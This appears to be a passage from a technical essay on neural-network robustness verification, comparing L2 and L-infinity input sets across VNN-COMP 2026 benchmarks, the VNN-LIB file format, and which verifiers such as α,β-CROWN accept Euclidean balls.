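Robustness at such a small radius is still worth proving. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Certification can also fail at even smaller radii. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.0009, less than a quarter of a brightness step, it certified only 39.1%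 of the images on average. Some of the others may be robust, since the verifier could have run out of time.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, which needs a different justification. They argue that each pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. If a program first rounded every pixel to black or white, changes of less than 0.5 to a purely black-and-white image would have no effect. But people see shades of grey, and at a radius of 0.4 a faint new bar might turn a 4 into a 9.

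The ink argument doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate shades carry information. The common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is also eight times the precision of the file, so neither argument supports it. A project that uses this radius needs another reason, such as evidence about the attacks or camera noise it expects.

### Input sets in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, represents current practice well because both users and developers of verifiers propose its benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The report by Ladner and colleagues includes the proposers' descriptions of 23 benchmarks. The table groups these 23 by the input set the proposers describe.

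| Input set | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes to an image | 4 | 323 |
| A separate interval for each input | 8 | 1,601 |
| A ball in a latent space, metric not stated | 1 | 72 |
| A ring between two levels of a function | 1 | 80 |
| Shape not stated | 9 | 1,147 |
| No description yet | 7 | 395 |

No proposer mentions an L2 ball. At least 12 of the 23 described benchmarks use boxes, and the true number is higher. For example, the proposers of the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu don't state the shape, but its properties give each input its own range, which defines a box.

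Three of the four L-infinity benchmarks come with radii, which cover 305 instances. If the traffic-sign radii refer to pixel values from 0 to 255, 229 of these instances use one brightness step, 40 use CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255 or 8/255, and 36 use traffic-sign radii of 3 to 15 steps. The precision argument can justify the 229, or three-quarters of the total, though 200 of them come from a single benchmark of vision transformers. In the fourth benchmark, VGGNet16, some properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. When only selected pixels may change, the set of allowed inputs is still a box, with zero-width intervals for the other pixels.

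Most of the other box benchmarks didn't require a choice of distance. The cersyve benchmark, on control systems, requires a safety property to hold in every state between given limits. Another encodes logic puzzles, with each input between 0 and 1. These sets are boxes because each variable has its own range, so the large number of boxes doesn't show that the proposers prefer L-infinity to L2 as a measure of closeness.

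The MetaRoom benchmark uses a box to approximate the images a robot's camera can produce when it moves by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle. As the camera moves along one axis, the possible images form a curve in a space with 5,376 coordinates. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel. A proof for the box covers the camera movement, but it also covers images that combine pixels from different camera positions. The verifier might fail on one of those even if the network is right about every image the camera can produce.

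The competition's rules may also help keep L2 out. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for input sets that their tools can't read. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because one vote is enough to enter the extended track, which is scored separately. The α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier can handle L2 balls, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 23 described benchmarks and did not mention an L2 ball in any of them.

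### How VNN-LIB describes an input set

The competition uses a file format called VNN-LIB, in which each file describes a counterexample, as the queries that Vehicle generates do. Version 1.0 uses names such as X0 and X1 for inputs and Y0 and Y1 for outputs. For an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, a pixel with value 0.5 gets two conditions, X0 ≥ 0.4 and X0 ≤ 0.6, and every other pixel gets a similar pair. A software developer's post, *TorchVNNLIB*, describes the more complex properties as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

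Version 2.0 can also express an L2 ball. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a formal grammar in which constraints may add, subtract and multiply variables. With two inputs, a centre of (0.5, 0.5) and a radius of 0.1, the L2 ball is:

```
(assert (<= (+ (* (- X[0] 0.5) (- X[0] 0.5))
               (* (- X[1] 0.5) (- X[1] 0.5))) 0.01))
```

The format has no square root, but it doesn't need one because both sides of the inequality can be squared. For an MNIST image, the constraint would have 784 squared terms.

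Published accounts differ on whether version 2.0 added arithmetic operations. According to Roy and colleagues, it has the same ones as version 1.0. Ladner and colleagues present nonlinear operations as an addition and write that version 1.0 could not even express linear arithmetic constraints. The accounts probably differ because version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so each tool accepted its own variant. A constraint was available only if the verifier's developers had implemented it.

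This is still partly true. The VNN-LIB 2.0 release notice lists "logics", subsets of the language that different verifiers may support, so a file with a quadratic constraint can be valid even if a particular verifier can't process it. Every regular-track benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, and four extended-track benchmarks came only in version 2.0. One of these four has "non_linear" in its name, so it may already use such constraints, but its description isn't available yet.

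Some proposers avoid the limits of the format by moving part of the specification into the network. A power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to check physical constraints, so its designers added layers that compute them. An aircraft-taxiing benchmark compares outputs with inputs, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

The same trick would work for an L2 ball. One could add an output that computes the squared distance from the centre, limit the inputs to the enclosing box, and require this output to be at most r² in any counterexample. The file would then contain only simple inequalities. The verifier would still have to bound the squares inside the network, and would probably lose precision until it split the box into smaller pieces.

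### Tools that accept Euclidean balls

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, accepts L2 balls, and Jiang and colleagues used it to certify CURE in L2. Affine-image SDP-CROWN, the newer verifier by Chiu and colleagues, also takes the L2 ball directly. SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so adapting it to L2 would presumably take little work.

L2 balls don't appear in the competition descriptions of the tools in second to sixth place. PyRAT and CORA represent sets as zonotopes, which are flat-sided shapes formed by adding line segments. NNV uses star sets, which normally have flat sides too, and Vibecheck uses both shapes alongside bound propagation. NeuralSAT combines a logic solver with linear programs. A flat-sided shape can enclose an L2 ball but can't match it exactly.

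Sometimes only the part of a tool that reads the specification prevents it from handling an L2 ball. The function in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* returns one list of lower input limits and one of upper limits, which leaves no place for a quadratic constraint. SobolBox, which mainly searches for counterexamples, also extracts limits for each input. It treats the network as a black box, so it could probably search an L2 ball if its developers changed this step.

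### Aircraft, text and latent spaces

The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. One of the benchmark's ten properties applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft using the system flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The engineers chose these limits to describe a type of encounter. The resulting set of inputs has no reference input at its centre and no radius, so there is no need to choose between L2 and L-infinity.

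A ball would be relevant if the question were how much sensor error is tolerable at a particular reading. Even then, instruments usually have separate error limits, so a box with a different interval for each input would fit better than an L2 ball.

Text needs a different approach because one cannot add 0.01 to a word. The safeNLP benchmark uses two datasets, one of which contains questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers produced variants of each sentence with the same meaning by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing. Sentence-BERT, a language model, then converted each variant into a list of numbers called an embedding. The specification requires the network to give the same class to every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all variants of a sentence.

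The designers describe such boxes as more precise than cubes with equal sides. For example, suppose the variants change one of the 30 coordinates by up to 0.3 and the other 29 by up to 0.03. A cube around the original sentence has to allow 0.3 in every direction, so its volume is 10²⁹ times that of the box. An L2 ball that contains the box needs a radius of 0.34. The ball limits combinations of changes more strictly than the cube, but still allows any single coordinate to change by more than 0.3.

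This comparison supports using boxes with individual intervals over both kinds of ball, but it gives little basis for choosing between L2 and L-infinity. A separate argument for L2 is that people often compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. If two embeddings have length 1, their squared L2 distance is 2 minus twice this cosine, so a small L2 distance always means a small angle. No box in the embedding space gives such a precise limit on the angle. But a small angle is only a rough sign that two sentences have the same meaning, and many points in an L2 ball or a box correspond to no sentence at all.

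Generative models, which turn a short list of numbers called latent variables into an image, offer another way to describe realistic changes. If the verifier analyses the generator and the classifier as one network, a small region of latent variables can represent changes that are large in pixel distance, such as slanting a digit. Chiu and colleagues call Euclidean geometry "the natural model" for such changes. One supporting reason is that many generators draw their latent variables from independent normal distributions with the same spread. The probability density then depends only on L2 distance from the origin, so no axis is special.

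Actual benchmarks do not necessarily follow this reasoning. One of the competition's image generators takes four latent variables and the distance to a vehicle as inputs, and the specification limits each to a small range. In the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, two latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8. A third benchmark uses a ball in latent space to describe slanted digits. The Marabou team proposed this benchmark, and Marabou requires linear constraints, so the ball is presumably a box.

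With so few latent variables, this choice matters much less than it does for images. In four dimensions, the corners of a box are only twice as far from the centre as the middles of its faces, and an L2 ball of the same radius fills 31% of the box. A verifier can therefore enclose the L2 ball in a box without adding points very far from the centre, but the box would be a poor substitute for the ball in a generator with hundreds of latent variables.

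### Convenience and comparability in recent papers

Geng and colleagues say that verification researchers rarely use L2 because it is "less computationally efficient" than L-infinity. Whether this is true depends on the method. In timings by Weng and colleagues, L2 was much slower with an optimisation solver but not with the dual-norm formula. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, which cannot represent an L2 ball exactly.

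They acknowledge that it is very hard to define formally when two inputs are similar. They ask whether an image should count as similar to a cropped version of itself, and whether two sentences should count as similar if they differ by a synonym. They use L-infinity because it is the common formulation in the field, without claiming that it settles these questions.

Le and Cao use L-infinity for comparability, "following other research" on local robustness. They say robustness matters because real inputs can contain sensor noise or uncorrected errors. But they chose a range of radii in which the verifier certified most images at the small radii and few at the large ones, rather than basing the range on measurements of such noise. This suits a study of how much networks differ, but it doesn't show whether the certified balls cover the noise in images of Mars.

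Le and Cao also show that using the same metric is not enough to make results comparable. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. The accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They compare this spread with the improvements in certified robustness that 11 papers report without confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points.

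The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the papers trained networks specifically for certification, and that training may make results more consistent. Differences between networks are also likely to be largest at a radius where about half of the images pass. Still, if two papers use the same metric and radius but train only one network each, the random seed could easily explain a difference of a few points.
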